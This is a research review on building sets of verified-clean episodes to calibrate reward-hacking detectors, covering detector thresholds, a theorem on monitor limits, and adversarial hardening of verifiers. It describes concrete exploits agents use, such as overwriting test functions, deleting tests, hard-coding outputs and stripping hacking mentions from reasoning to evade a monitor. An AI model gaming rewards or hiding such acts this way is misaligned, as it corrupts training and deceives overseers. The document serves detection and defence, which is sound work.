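# Small sets of verified-clean episodes for calibrating reward-gaming detectors

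## Why a gaming detector needs episodes known to be clean

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever scored well more likely next time. The score is called the reward, and the verifier may be a test suite, another model or a person. An episode is one complete attempt at one task, including the model's reasoning, actions, outputs and reward. Developers of large language models rely on reinforcement learning after the initial training on text, especially for mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers.

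A verifier checks only a stand-in for the task. When a coding agent's program fails a test, the agent can fix the program or, as in an example from *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), delete the test that exposes the bug. Either way, the remaining tests pass and the agent gets the same reward. Gaming, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, is earning or trying to earn reward by means other than doing the intended task. The specific method, here deleting the test, is an exploit.

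A gaming detector gives every episode a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A natural way to set the threshold is to use the scores of clean episodes, meaning episodes free of gaming. An anchor set is a collection of episodes judged clean on evidence other than the detector's own score and the training reward.

### From a score to an alarm

Detectors differ mostly in what they look at. A language model can read an episode's transcript and grade it. In *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), for example, GPT-5.4 graded agents' work on command-line tasks from 0 to 1. A probe is a small classifier that reads the agent's activations, the internal numbers its network computes while it writes. An anomaly detector needs no examples of gaming because it learns what normal episodes look like and scores a new one by how much it differs from them.

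Some of these scores rank episodes very well. Jiang and colleagues combined activation classifiers with simple features of the finished code and reached an AUC of 0.997. AUC is the probability that a random gaming episode scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 is chance), and here both episodes came from the same programming problem. But a good ranking does not determine which score should trigger an alarm. A suspicion score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of gaming, and two detectors that both use 0.7 as the threshold can have quite different false-alarm rates.

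The standard way to turn a detector's scores into alarms is to run it on clean episodes and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, say 5%, score higher. That share is the false-alarm rate, and the share of gaming episodes that score above the threshold is the detection rate. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) set 5% thresholds this way for both probes and language-model judges. They had to use labelled examples from the environment under study for the judges, because they found accurate calibration difficult without them.

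The choice of false-alarm rate matters because training produces so many episodes. A run in their coding environment takes 400 steps of 256 episodes each, or 102,400 in all. If all of them were clean, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would still raise about 5,100 alarms, and one with a 1% rate about 1,000.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The clearest statement of what a detector needs from its reference data is older than most work on gaming in language models. In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, a research group known as ARC, set out an approach in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting at what a model internally represents but may not report.)

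His example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. It may also predict that picture because a thief will swap in a fake or tamper with the cameras. The two pictures are identical, so inspecting them is no use. The proposal is to look at how the model arrives at its prediction:

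1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's own computation, of why it predicts a diamond on camera in those situations. This is the "normal reason".
3. For a new situation, test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.
4. If it does not, flag the case.

For gaming, "the tests pass" replaces "the diamond is on camera", and the normal reason for passing is that the program computes the right answer. The method's main appeal is that nobody needs to know in advance what the exploits look like. Unlike ordinary outlier detection, it looks for results produced in an abnormal way, whether or not the input looks unusual.

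The whole proposal depends on step 1, and it assumes that a dataset is available in which the diamond's appearance is always due to the diamond. An appendix relaxes this assumption a little by allowing bad reasons a total probability below a small constant ε on the reference data. The algorithm considers every set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the good results, and treats a new case as suspicious if any of these sets fails to explain it. This rule is deliberately conservative, and it cannot distinguish an honest reason rarer than ε from tampering. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the reference data, a clever new defence against a robber may look as abnormal as a disabled camera.

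The full version of this plan does not exist yet. In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation", and finding explanations for large networks is still an unsolved problem. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who returned to lead the group that year, estimated about a 10% chance that it would reach its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI.

Today, people can test only statistical substitutes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when one set of names appeared in the prompt and to use a faulty rule of thumb when another set appeared. They fitted detectors on a trusted set of easy questions with correct-answer names, then tested them on hard questions with both sets of names. One typical score measured how far a new activation pattern was from the trusted average,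 relative to the trusted set's spread. The best detector averaged an AUC of 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on the other, where detection was close to chance on many tasks outside arithmetic. These methods need a clean reference set, but even with one, no detector worked across all models and tasks.

### What happens when the baseline comes from training itself

Using the current training batch as the baseline for normal behavior and flagging the most suspicious 1% of episodes is reasonable only while gaming is rare. Reinforcement learning tends to make gaming common because it amplifies whatever earns reward, so the detector needs a baseline of episodes known to be clean.

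The coding environment of Wong and colleagues shows how quickly this can happen. The tasks are 992 medium and hard programming exercises from LeetCode, and the model is Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that solves about 20% of them before training. An answer earns 0.5 for compiling and 3.0 more for passing all the tests. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real one. A replacement that does nothing raises no error, so a wrong answer earns the full 3.5. Trained models also wrote subtler versions, such as tests that matched their own wrong solution or printed values without checking them.

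Nobody prompted the model to overwrite the test function, and before training it tried to in only 0.09% of its answers. But the training algorithm compares 16 attempts at the same problem and reinforces the ones that beat the group's average. On a hard problem where the honest attempts all score 0.5, an attempt that overwrites the test function scores far above that average. In an earlier version of the environment, the exploit appeared in every run after roughly 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training the models gamed 79% of evaluation episodes. In a further 14%, they solved the problem and overwrote the function anyway. In the newer version, all unmonitored runs on the standard problems also ended in gaming. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also reports a hack rate of 79.0% for Qwen3-4B without intervention, and 75.2% for the larger Qwen3-8B.

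Of every 100 episodes, 79 are gaming, but the "top 1%" rule flags only one. Even a detector that ranks every episode perfectly therefore catches at most 1 in 79 gaming episodes, about 1.3%, or 1 in 93 if the 14% also count as gaming. In general, a rule that flags a fixed share *a* of all episodes can catch at most *a*/*g* of the gaming once the gaming share *g* exceeds *a*, however good the detector is.

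A threshold set on clean anchors stays at the same score however much the model games its reward, so the number of alarms rises with the gaming. The last column below uses illustrative values of 1% for the false-alarm rate on the anchors and 80% for the detection rate.

| Gaming share of episodes | Most gaming a "top 1%" rule can catch | Episodes flagged by an anchor threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (before training) | all of it | 1.1% |
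| 20% | 5% | 16.8% |
| 79% (after training) | 1.3% | 63.4% |

Before training the two rules behave almost identically, which is why the weakness of the first is easy to miss in a pilot test.

Restricting the baseline to episodes that earned full reward makes the problem worse. The filter removes honest failures and keeps successful exploits, so the share of gaming episodes can only rise. An anomaly detector fitted to this baseline would flag honest solutions as anomalies, because overwriting the function would be the most common way of passing the tests.

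A better idea is to freeze a baseline from the start of training. In this environment it would have been nearly clean, since only 0.09% of answers touched the test function at that point. But the researchers know that figure only because they also ran the original tests, which the model could not overwrite. An anchor set requires this kind of outside evidence, because without it the cleanness of early episodes is a guess. That guess would be wrong in the medical-advice environment of Wong and colleagues, where the exploit is to agree with a patient's mistaken suggestion, because the model was already gaming some of the time before training began.

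### The limit on what a training record can reveal

One might still hope that a cleverer analysis of the training data could make up for the missing evidence. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that no such analysis can guarantee detection. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind in which an automatic check awards the reward.)

In their setting, the verifier returns *R*(*x*, *y*) for a prompt *x* and a response *y*, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A hidden value, *c*(*x*, *y*), is 1 if the response is truly correct and 0 otherwise. The verifier accepts every correct response, so *c* ≤ *R*, and a hack is a response with *R* = 1 and *c* = 0. A monitor has access to the whole training record: every prompt, response and verdict, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients. The verdicts are its only information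 about correctness. The verifier, the distribution of prompts, the starting model and the training algorithm stay fixed.

The proof compares two possible worlds, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some of the accepted responses that the model produces are wrong. Training is the same in both, with identical starting models and the same random choices. If the two training records match up to some step, then at the next step both runs draw the same prompt and produce the same response. The verifier returns the same verdict in both because its verdict depends only on *x* and *y*, not on *c*. Both runs then make the same update, so the records still match. By induction, they match at every step.

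The verdict is the only step at which correctness could have affected the record, and it doesn't. A monitor that depends only on the record must therefore make the same decision in both worlds, so it either raises a false alarm in the first or misses the hacks in the second. Neither a longer record nor a randomized decision helps. With randomization, the probability of an alarm is still the same in both worlds, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate.

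The alarm in this theorem concerns whether any hacks exist, while a companion result covers individual responses. Flipping the label of every accepted response in a world with both correct and hacked responses gives a second world that also contains gaming and produces the same record. A monitor's guess about any accepted response is therefore right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error probability is at least one half in at least one of them.

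The theorem should worry someone building a detector less than it first appears to. It is a worst-case statement over every labelling that fits the verdicts, including absurd ones in which a program that overwrites its own tests counts as correct work. Anyone who knows what the task was for can rule those out, and Moya and colleagues say that a monitor with such knowledge may succeed. The high AUC in *HACKTRACE* is consistent with the theorem, since its training labels came from hidden tests and a separate judge model. The result also doesn't depend much on the assumption that the verifier accepts all correct responses. Dropping that assumption only adds more possible labellings, and the two worlds that cause the problem are still among them. The theorem does show that a detector can succeed only by using task knowledge or labels that the reward did not supply.

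In a small experiment in the same paper, a language model had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, while the verifier checked only the last two digits. The prompts included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers revealed the true label of about a quarter of the accepted responses and used the exposed hacks to correct the training, 95.2% were correct.

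### What clean anchors add, and what they leave open

In the theorem, each audited label rules out every possible world that contradicts it. The audits in the digit experiment found both hacks and correct answers, but an anchor set contains only clean episodes. However many anchors it has, it cannot rule out a world with no gaming anywhere, or one in which every accepted episode outside the set is gaming.

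To get further one has to assume that other clean episodes score the way the anchors do. Grant that, and the number of alarms becomes evidence. Let *a* be the false-alarm rate measured on the anchors, *d* the unknown detection rate, *g* the share of gaming, and *F* the share of current episodes that the detector flags. Then

*F* = (1 − *g*)*a* + *gd*.

Since *d* cannot exceed 1, *g* ≥ (*F* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). If the false-alarm rate is 1% and the detector flags 63.4% of episodes, at least 63% of all episodes must be gaming. Calculating this bound requires no examples of gaming. Under the "top 1%" rule, *F* is always 1%, so the number of alarms gives no information about *g*.

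The result is harder to interpret when *F* equals *a*. Either there is no gaming, or the detector flags gaming exactly as often as it flags honest work. The anchors can't distinguish these cases because they fix the false-alarm rate but don't directly measure the detection rate.

Bercovich and colleagues collected 3,632 episodes in which agents, prompted to look for exploits, beat the verifier without doing the task, and used 2,352 legitimate runs as the clean comparison. GPT-5.4 scored the gaming episodes in three forms: complete, with the reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of hacking, and with all commentary removed so that only actions and their results remained. The clean runs had the same average score and a 5% false-alarm rate in all three comparisons, but the detection rate fell from 82% for the complete episodes to 62% for the rewritten ones and 44% for those without commentary.

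The same thing can happen without anyone editing a transcript. Wong and colleagues built a probe to catch invented facts in short biographies. It caught 68% of the gaming in its training data but only about 30% of the gaming that emerged during reinforcement learning. Measuring such a drop requires labelled examples of the current model's gaming, which a clean set by definition doesn't contain.

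## What counts as a clean episode

People who call an episode clean can mean at least three different things:

- Correct outcome: the agent's final work does what the task asked for.
- No successful exploit: the agent did not obtain reward for work it had not done.
- No attempt: the agent did not even try to obtain reward that way.

These differ in more than strictness. Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the median of a list. A test file, which the agent can edit, checks the function on three lists.

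| | Correct outcome | Incorrect outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **No attempt** | The agent sorts the list and handles odd and even lengths properly. | The agent sorts the list but forgets to average the two middle values when the length is even. |
| **Attempt** | The agent deletes a test it cannot pass, then finds its bug and writes a correct function anyway. | The agent returns the expected answers for the three test lists and zero for any other list. |

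The no-attempt standard keeps the top row and the correct-outcome standard keeps the left column, so each admits an episode that the other rejects. Requiring only that no exploit succeeded is usually the loosest choice. It keeps three of the cells, and whether it also keeps the bottom-right one depends on the verifier. The exploit succeeds if the verifier runs only the three known lists, but if the verifier adds a fourth, the same program earns nothing and the episode counts as clean. The label changes even though the agent behaved identically, which is odd for a detector's reference data. A gaming detector is supposed to find failed attempts as well as successful ones, so only the no-attempt standard matches its target.

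### Attempts and successes in HACKTRACE

Jiang and colleagues' coding data show how much the choice matters. They collected 173,561 episodes in which Qwen3-8B worked on competitive-programming problems, with up to three turns per problem and test results after each failed turn. The agent could rewrite both its solution and the test file in one version of the environment, while the test file was read-only in the other. In both versions, the researchers prompted the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and in the read-only version they added that printing the expected outputs would count as success.

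Each episode has two labels. The attempt label is positive if the final files show test tampering, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of the visible test inputs or some other bypass of the evaluation. The success label is positive if the attempt label is positive and the solution passes the visible tests but fails a hidden set of 12 tests.

GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 of the episodes individually, with access to the problem, the original and final tests, the final files and the test results. A rule labelled the other 36,661 negative because they had failed the visible tests and left the test file unchanged.

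To audit the labels, an annotator from outside the team classified 305 episodes without seeing the judge's verdicts, using a language model to help read the code. The annotator agreed with the attempt label on 97.0% of them and confirmed all 30 of the rule-labelled negatives in the sample. Of the nine disagreements, five concerned edits to the test file that the annotator did not regard as shortcuts, two were borderline cases of special treatment for a visible input, and two were plain errors by the judge. The sample deliberately covered every category of episode, so the 3% disagreement rate is not an estimate of the error rate in the whole collection. Gemini 2.5 Pro separately reviewed 107,035 episodes from earlier batches and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of them.

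An earlier version of the labels was noticeably worse because the researchers had sent the judge only episodes that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and had skipped very short solutions. That screen is sensible for finding successful exploits, which must pass the visible tests, but it missed 8,413 episodes with attempts, or 4.8% of the collection. In many of these, the agent removed all or most of the test file's contents and submitted no solution. The researchers discovered the problem when they judged a random sample of 1,000 skipped episodes from the editable-test version and found 104 shortcuts. Of the 901 episodes in that sample that represent those still unjudged, five contained shortcuts.

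Jiang and colleagues then trained detectors on each label and compared them on new problems. Where the test file was editable, activation-based detectors trained on successful exploits recognised successful exploits with AUCs of 0.882 to 0.987. Their AUCs were only 0.133 to 0.650 for ranking attempts above honest episodes on the same problem. At 0.133, the honest episode got the higher suspicion score in about 87% of pairs. Training the same detectors on attempts instead raised these AUCs to between 0.962 and 0.998.

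The detector's training labels may explain this. Of the 11,003 shortcuts the agent took in training episodes with editable tests, only 294 count as successful exploits, so the success label marks the other 10,709 as normal behaviour.

Another possible explanation was that the detectors had seen too little test tampering, since 97.6% of the successful exploits in the training data came from read-only problems. To check, the researchers retrained two detectors on editable-test episodes alone, with 294 positive examples for each label. The two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.99 when trained on attempts, but only 0.44 and 0.18 when trained on successes. Removing the failed attempts from the negative examples raised the lower scores only to 0.51 and 0.65.

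The reversal also appeared with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when it could edit the tests. The reversal did not appear on read-only problems, where training on successes lowered AUC on failed attempts by 0.05 to 0.15 for some detectors and by almost nothing for others.

### Anchors chosen because no exploit succeeded

An anchor set would have the same fault if its episodes were chosen only because no exploit succeeded. Of the 15,200 editable-test episodes that Jiang and colleagues held out for testing, 333 were successful exploits. A shortcut appeared in 2,145 (14%) of the remaining 14,867. On the read-only problems, the corresponding share was 5.5%.

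If a detector ranked every attempt above every honest episode, and its threshold were set to flag 5% of those 14,867 episodes, it would flag 743 attempts and no honest episodes. It would miss the other 1,402 attempts, about two thirds of the total. It would miss new attempts of the same kind at about the same rate, and successful ones too if they look like the failures. The person setting the threshold would believe that the false-alarm rate was 5%, when it was zero and the detector was missing most of the attempts it could have caught.

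Labeling errors in the anchors can do more damage if the anchors also serve as training data. Two of the detectors trained on the earlier, incomplete labels had learned from episodes with emptied test files marked as negative. They ranked such episodes below honest failures, with AUCs of 0.16 and 0.20, although a third detector had an AUC of 0.80.

An episode with a failed exploit attempt should not count as clean, even if the attempt earns no reward and so is not reinforced by training. A detector that reads the agent's behaviour often can't tell whether an exploit will work. If its threshold is set so that deleting tests goes unflagged when it fails to earn reward, the detector will usually miss successful deletions too.

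### Hard cases

An honest failure is clean under every standard except one that requires a correct outcome. Calibration sets should include honest failures, even though correct episodes are easier to verify, because some detectors flag failure itself.

In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built an environment in which honest failure and gaming can produce the same score. The agent must reconcile orders with delivery records, and its score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. In each of three scripted episodes, the agent starts with six orders, gets only three right, and still scores 1.0. In one episode, it works through all six but makes mistakes on three. In another, it reconciles three and marks the rest complete anyway. In the last, it reconciles three and removes the rest from the list. To separate these episodes, Kezendirane undoes the suspect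 action in the final state and recomputes the score. The honest failure still scores 1.0, while the other two drop to 0.5.

In a larger run, a monitor based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 48% of the honest failures and 35% of the honest successes. A set of clean episodes with only correct outcomes would not have shown the higher rate for failures.

Several recent benchmarks count failed exploits, such as an unsuccessful attempt to edit the tests, against the agent. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs on *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, and only eight of those attempts earned any reward. One model edited the program that collects its changes to hide some of them, but this had no effect because the verifier used its own copy of the code. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026)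 has a separate category for exploits that the agent found or tried but that earned no reward. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) logs attempts to crash or stall the evaluation, even though its scoring gives them no credit.

An episode is harder to classify when the agent edits the test files but also submits a correct solution. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems with known faults in their tests, some of which rejected valid answers. Across the four main conditions, agents edited the test files in 95 episodes and submitted a correct solution in 70 of them. Gomez counts all 95 as gaming but publishes the breakdown, so readers who care only whether the solution is correct can reclassify those 70.

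Whether any exploit "succeeded" in those 70 episodes depends on the definition. None did under HACKTRACE's success label, because the solutions were correct. Under Kezendirane's test, an exploit succeeds if it raises the score, so an edit that made a faulty checker accept a correct solution did succeed.

Some edits to tests are legitimate, because a bug fix that changes what a program should do can make old tests wrong. In *FrogNano*, a report on training a small coding agent, Sordoni, Cui and colleagues (2026) tell their judge model to check the agent's new assertion against the reference solution, also called the gold patch. If the reference solution satisfies the assertion, the agent was adapting the test and not weakening it. In one of their examples, the correct fix stops a function from raising an error when it receives no arguments, so the old test for that error has to go. A rule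 that treats every changed test file as gaming would exclude such episodes from the anchors, which then couldn't show how often the detector flags them.

A correct hard-coded answer can be legitimate or a shortcut. The two plain errors in the HACKTRACE audit were programs that always print the same output, on problems where that output is correct for every input, so those episodes are clean. But in 150 read-only episodes, the agent took a shortcut and its solution still passed the hidden tests. An anchor set that required only a hidden-test pass would include these episodes, though they would be a small part of it, since the judge classified more than 16,000 read-only episodes as honest and correct.

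Whether opening a file counts against an episode depends on the file. Gomez does not count reading the tests, although most of the confirmed gaming in that study involved reading them and then copying the answers into the code. *Incident-Arena* (2026) places probing for solution files in a broad "attempt" tier, below the tier for actual exploits.

Sordoni and colleagues give the most detailed rules. They treat reading visible tests as normal work, along with reading old versions of the code to find out when a bug appeared. They count obtaining the hidden tests as gaming, even if the agent never uses them. They also count searching the repository for the task's issue number in an apparent attempt to find the hidden tests, even though the tests aren't there. An agent that opens hidden tests out of curiosity therefore fails the no-attempt standard. This is harsh, but people building an anchor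 set can usually replace the episode with another.

The definitions are hardest to apply when a task's instructions permit the shortcut. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses prompts that range from a request to hack at every opportunity to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. One prompt in between makes passing the grading script the only goal and calls the task description "merely … a guide". An agent that hard-codes the outputs under this prompt has done what it was asked. It seems wrong to accuse it of gaming, even though its code may be identical to that of an agent that had no permission.

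HACKTRACE counts such permitted shortcuts as positives. The safe choice is to exclude them from the anchors without labeling them as gaming, because a threshold that accepts them will also accept the same code when nobody has permitted it.

Permission can also change how often shortcuts occur. When Jiang and colleagues removed permission from the read-only prompt, the share of episodes with a shortcut fell from 22% to 0.9%. With editable tests, removing "by any means necessary" did not reduce the share, which was 19.5% in the new episodes compared with 16.3% in the original test set. A provocative prompt therefore doesn't fully explain the 14% contamination in the example above, though it probably does explain the 5.5% on read-only problems.

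### Acts and intentions

One objection to the word "attempt" is that it implies purpose, which a log may not reveal. An agent that marks an unfinished order complete may be cheating or may have lost track of what it has done, and the log looks the same either way. Unless someone can establish what the agent meant to do, nobody can certify that it made no attempt to cheat.

Researchers usually label the agent's acts. Kezendirane records an attempt whenever the agent removes an unresolved required order from the list, or marks an order complete without an entry citing valid evidence for it. The paper acknowledges that these labels cannot distinguish deliberate gaming from confusion. Similarly, when analyzing when exploits begin, *BenchShield* (2026) records the observable condition that made the exploit possible and infers nothing about hidden motivation. Cole and colleagues look for commands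 that show the agent pursuing the score without doing the intended work. According to Gomez, act-based rules have the advantage that researchers can fix them before seeing the data and apply them regardless of whether the solution is later judged correct.

This reply works better for choosing anchors than for accusing agents of cheating. A rule about acts will sometimes count a confused agent as a cheat, which is unfair in a benchmark that ranks models, but in an anchor set the only result is the loss of a clean episode. That loss still matters a little, because confused agents are the sort of honest agents that a detector might flag, and the measured false-alarm rate will no longer include them.

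Deciding whether an edit weakens a test still takes judgement. Sordoni and colleagues report roughly five borderline verdicts, in which the agent's new test was as strict as the old one but matched the agent's own solution, which may have been wrong. Their judge can answer "unclear" as well as "clean" or "hack", and an episode with an unclear verdict should not be used as an anchor.

A checker can detect an act only if it leaves a trace in what the checker reads. The HACKTRACE labels describe only the final files, so an episode could count as free of attempts even if the agent weakened a test in its first turn and restored it in its last.

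### What to record with each anchor

In practice, "no attempt" means that a particular checker found no acts of the kinds it looked for in the evidence it saw. Each anchor's record should therefore give the standard the episode met, the person, program or model version that checked it, the evidence the checker saw and the exploits it looked for. The record should also include the agent's instructions, since they may have permitted a shortcut.

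The list of exploits is the easiest item to leave out and perhaps the most useful. Kezendirane wrote a two-rule program that caught all 14 attempts at the known exploits in one set of episodes, with one false alarm among 35 honest failures. Neither rule covers padding, in which the agent adds orders from outside the task and completes them to raise its percentage, and the program flagged none of 25 scripted padding episodes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also flagged none, even when its prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. Its explanations usually mentioned the extra orders.

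In a run with a smaller Llama model as the agent, 284 submitted episodes contained neither known exploit, but in nine of them the agent had tried padding on its own. An anchor set certified by the two rules could include all nine. If the label lists the two exploits that the program checked, instead of just "clean", anyone who later learns about padding will know to recheck these anchors.

A claim that no exploit succeeded needs a different kind of record, one that shows whether the agent's actions affected the reward. According to *BenchShield*, the records that evaluation systems normally keep show this for almost no attempts. Certifying a run requires inspecting the environment for weaknesses and keeping extra logs while the agent works.

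Good records also make it possible to fix mistakes. Jiang and colleagues knew which episodes their first screen had skipped, so they could find the missing shortcuts by reviewing only those episodes.

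## Environments with their exploits removed

If no exploit in an environment works, an agent can earn full reward only by doing the task. Every fully rewarded episode then has a clean outcome, and nobody has to read the transcript to confirm it. Showing that no exploit works is hard. Engineers try to do so by moving the verifier out of the agent's reach, then attacking and repairing it until the attacks stop succeeding.

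### Moving the verifier out of reach

Many exploits are possible because the agent and the verifier share a machine. In a typical coding environment, the agent works in a container (an isolated file system with its own programs), and the tests later run in the same container. By then the agent may have changed the tests, the program that runs them, or a library they depend on.

The remedy is to run the tests in a second container that the agent cannot modify. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using this setup during training. Later history and leftover files were also removed from each code repository because they could expose the reference solution. A model judge also examined submissions that passed the tests, and any it classified as successful hacks received no reward.

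Some files must still be copied over for grading, and each is a possible route for an exploit. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues choose these files automatically. They run the reference solution in a throwaway container and compare the resulting file system with the original. The changed files, plus any locations the tests refer to, form a deliberately broad first list, which usually includes the agent's whole working directory. A model then checks that the converted task is still solvable.

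Separating the agent from the grader can't prevent every exploit. A verifier that measures a program's speed must run that program, so the agent's code still executes during grading. The separation can also fail. In an early version of a task from *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark in which agents repair broken server systems, an agent found a flaw that let it run its own commands on the grading machine.

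### Attack, repair and recheck

After separation, Zeng and colleagues run a loop with these steps:

1. **Attack.** A model reads the task, the verifier's source code and the list of transferred files, and tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three tries. A judge model decides whether a rewarded try was an exploit or a legitimate solution.
2. **Repair.** Another model studies the exploit and changes the verifier, the agent's container or the list of files. It also sees examples of legitimate solutions that must keep working.
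3. **Review.** A reviewing model rejects repairs that weaken real checks or change what counts as completing the task.
4. **Replay.** The repaired verifier grades a stored collection of legitimate solutions and has to accept all of them.
5. **Fresh solve.** A model that has seen neither the reference solution nor the verifier attempts the task from scratch and has to pass.

If a repair fails a check, the repairing model gets the reason and tries again. Otherwise the repaired environment becomes the next target. The loop runs for at most 15 rounds but can stop early once three attacks on a repaired version have failed.

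The fresh solve catches mistakes that the replay misses. One task required a command-line program that classifies images, and a repair shortened the list of transferred files. All 11 stored solutions still passed, but the fresh solver then wrote a valid program that needed a file missing from the list, and the verifier rejected it. The next repair put the file back and kept the new checks.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) applied an earlier version of the loop to KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks, where repairs were tested only against the reference solution to save effort. One repair blocked a legitimate way of compiling GPU code, and the check missed this because the reference solution did not use that method. An overly strict verifier also skews which clean episodes are available as anchors, because honest solutions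 of the kind it rejects never earn reward.

The loop repeats because fixing one exploit often reveals another. In a task about fixing a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, the agent could at first replace the real test files with its own. After a repair, the attacker disabled a comparison function that the new tests used from another library. The repairing model wrote its own comparison function, the attacker overwrote it, and the next repair put the comparison directly into the tests. Later attacks faked answers for the test cases or ended the tests early, and each led to another repair.

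Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the hardening, then attacked the final version three times and failed each time. It succeeded in all three attacks on a version that had been repaired only once, based on attacks collected beforehand. That repair had left the borrowed comparison function in place.

### How much hardening helps

The main test used 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, hardened the environments, and stronger models then attacked them, with three trials per task in each condition. The attackers worked without hints, with descriptions of eight publicly documented exploits, or with the verifier's source code. A trial counted as a successful attack only if it earned full reward and GPT-5.6-Sol judged it to be an exploit. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

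| Share of trials that succeed | Original | After separation | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with documented exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's source code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Legitimate solving | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation stops most of the documented exploits because they work by tampering with programs on the machine where the tests run. It does very little against an attacker who can read the checks and prepare files that satisfy them. The repairs help against this kind of attacker, who still succeeds most of the time.

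Removing the exploits reduces legitimate solving only slightly, by about two percentage points for Opus 5. The reduction stays this small only with the review, replay and fresh solve. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three, legitimate solving fell to 71.2%, while attacks with the source code still succeeded in 57.5% of trials.

Two other attackers showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate without hints fell from 43.5% to 7.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 23.2% to 8.2%. With the source code, GPT-5.6-Sol still succeeded in 49.3% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.2%.

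For someone collecting anchors for a long training run, the 63.1% figure is a safer guide than the 12.1%. An agent in training normally can't read the verifier, which is a reason to use the lower figure. But it may attempt tasks from the same environment thousands of times, and the rewards reinforce whatever passes the checks, so it could end up exploiting weaknesses that a newcomer without the source code would rarely find in three trials. Nobody has shown that training closes the whole gap between the two figures.

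The rate without hints also levelled off early, falling from 18.3% after two rounds of repair to 13.1% after five, but only to 12.1% after 15. Over the same rounds, the rate with source code fell from 76.8% to 72.9% and then 63.1%, so the loop was still removing weaknesses that attackers without the code seldom reached. Someone who tracked only the rate without hints might have stopped after five rounds.

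Three failed attacks are also weak evidence that any one task is free of exploits, because an exploit that works one time in three has about a 30% chance of failing three times in a row. After hardening, Opus 5 still beat 17.6% of the tasks at least once without hints, and 71.6% with the source code.

Results on other environments varied widely. On 155 automatically generated terminal tasks from a collection called SETA, Opus 5's success without hints fell only to 35.1%, from 90.1%. On 53 KernelBench tasks it fell from 93.1% to zero, but with the source code Opus 5 still succeeded in 81.1% of trials. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, hardening cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

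### Exploit-free for which attacker?

A better attacker may still exploit an environment that has resisted every attack so far. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how much this matters on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects.

The attacking model saw the bug report, the tests it had to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which it was told not to copy. It could propose up to three patches. Rajan counted a task as hackable if a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one of a set of trial inputs.

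| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable, counting only inputs described in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tasks and tests were the same in every row. An auditor using Sonnet 4 would have found no exploit in 38 of the 49 tasks. Sonnet 5.5's figures are averages over three runs. With the reference excerpt, only 14 tasks went unexploited in all three runs.

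The middle column probably overstates the problem, since a patch can differ from the reference solution and still be a valid fix. The last column is stricter because it counts only patches that behave differently on a case the bug report describes. Its figures are lower for every attacker, but the stronger model still breaks more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one. An agent in training would not normally have the reference excerpt, so the bottom row is closer to its situation.

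Rajan also found that models are poor judges of their own repairs. Of 105 model-written tests that either passed or failed on the reference solution, 65 failed, so they would have rejected correct work. In one run without a check against the reference solution, a judge model reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the new tests confirmed only one. This is a good reason to execute stored solutions in the replay step instead of asking a model whether they would pass.

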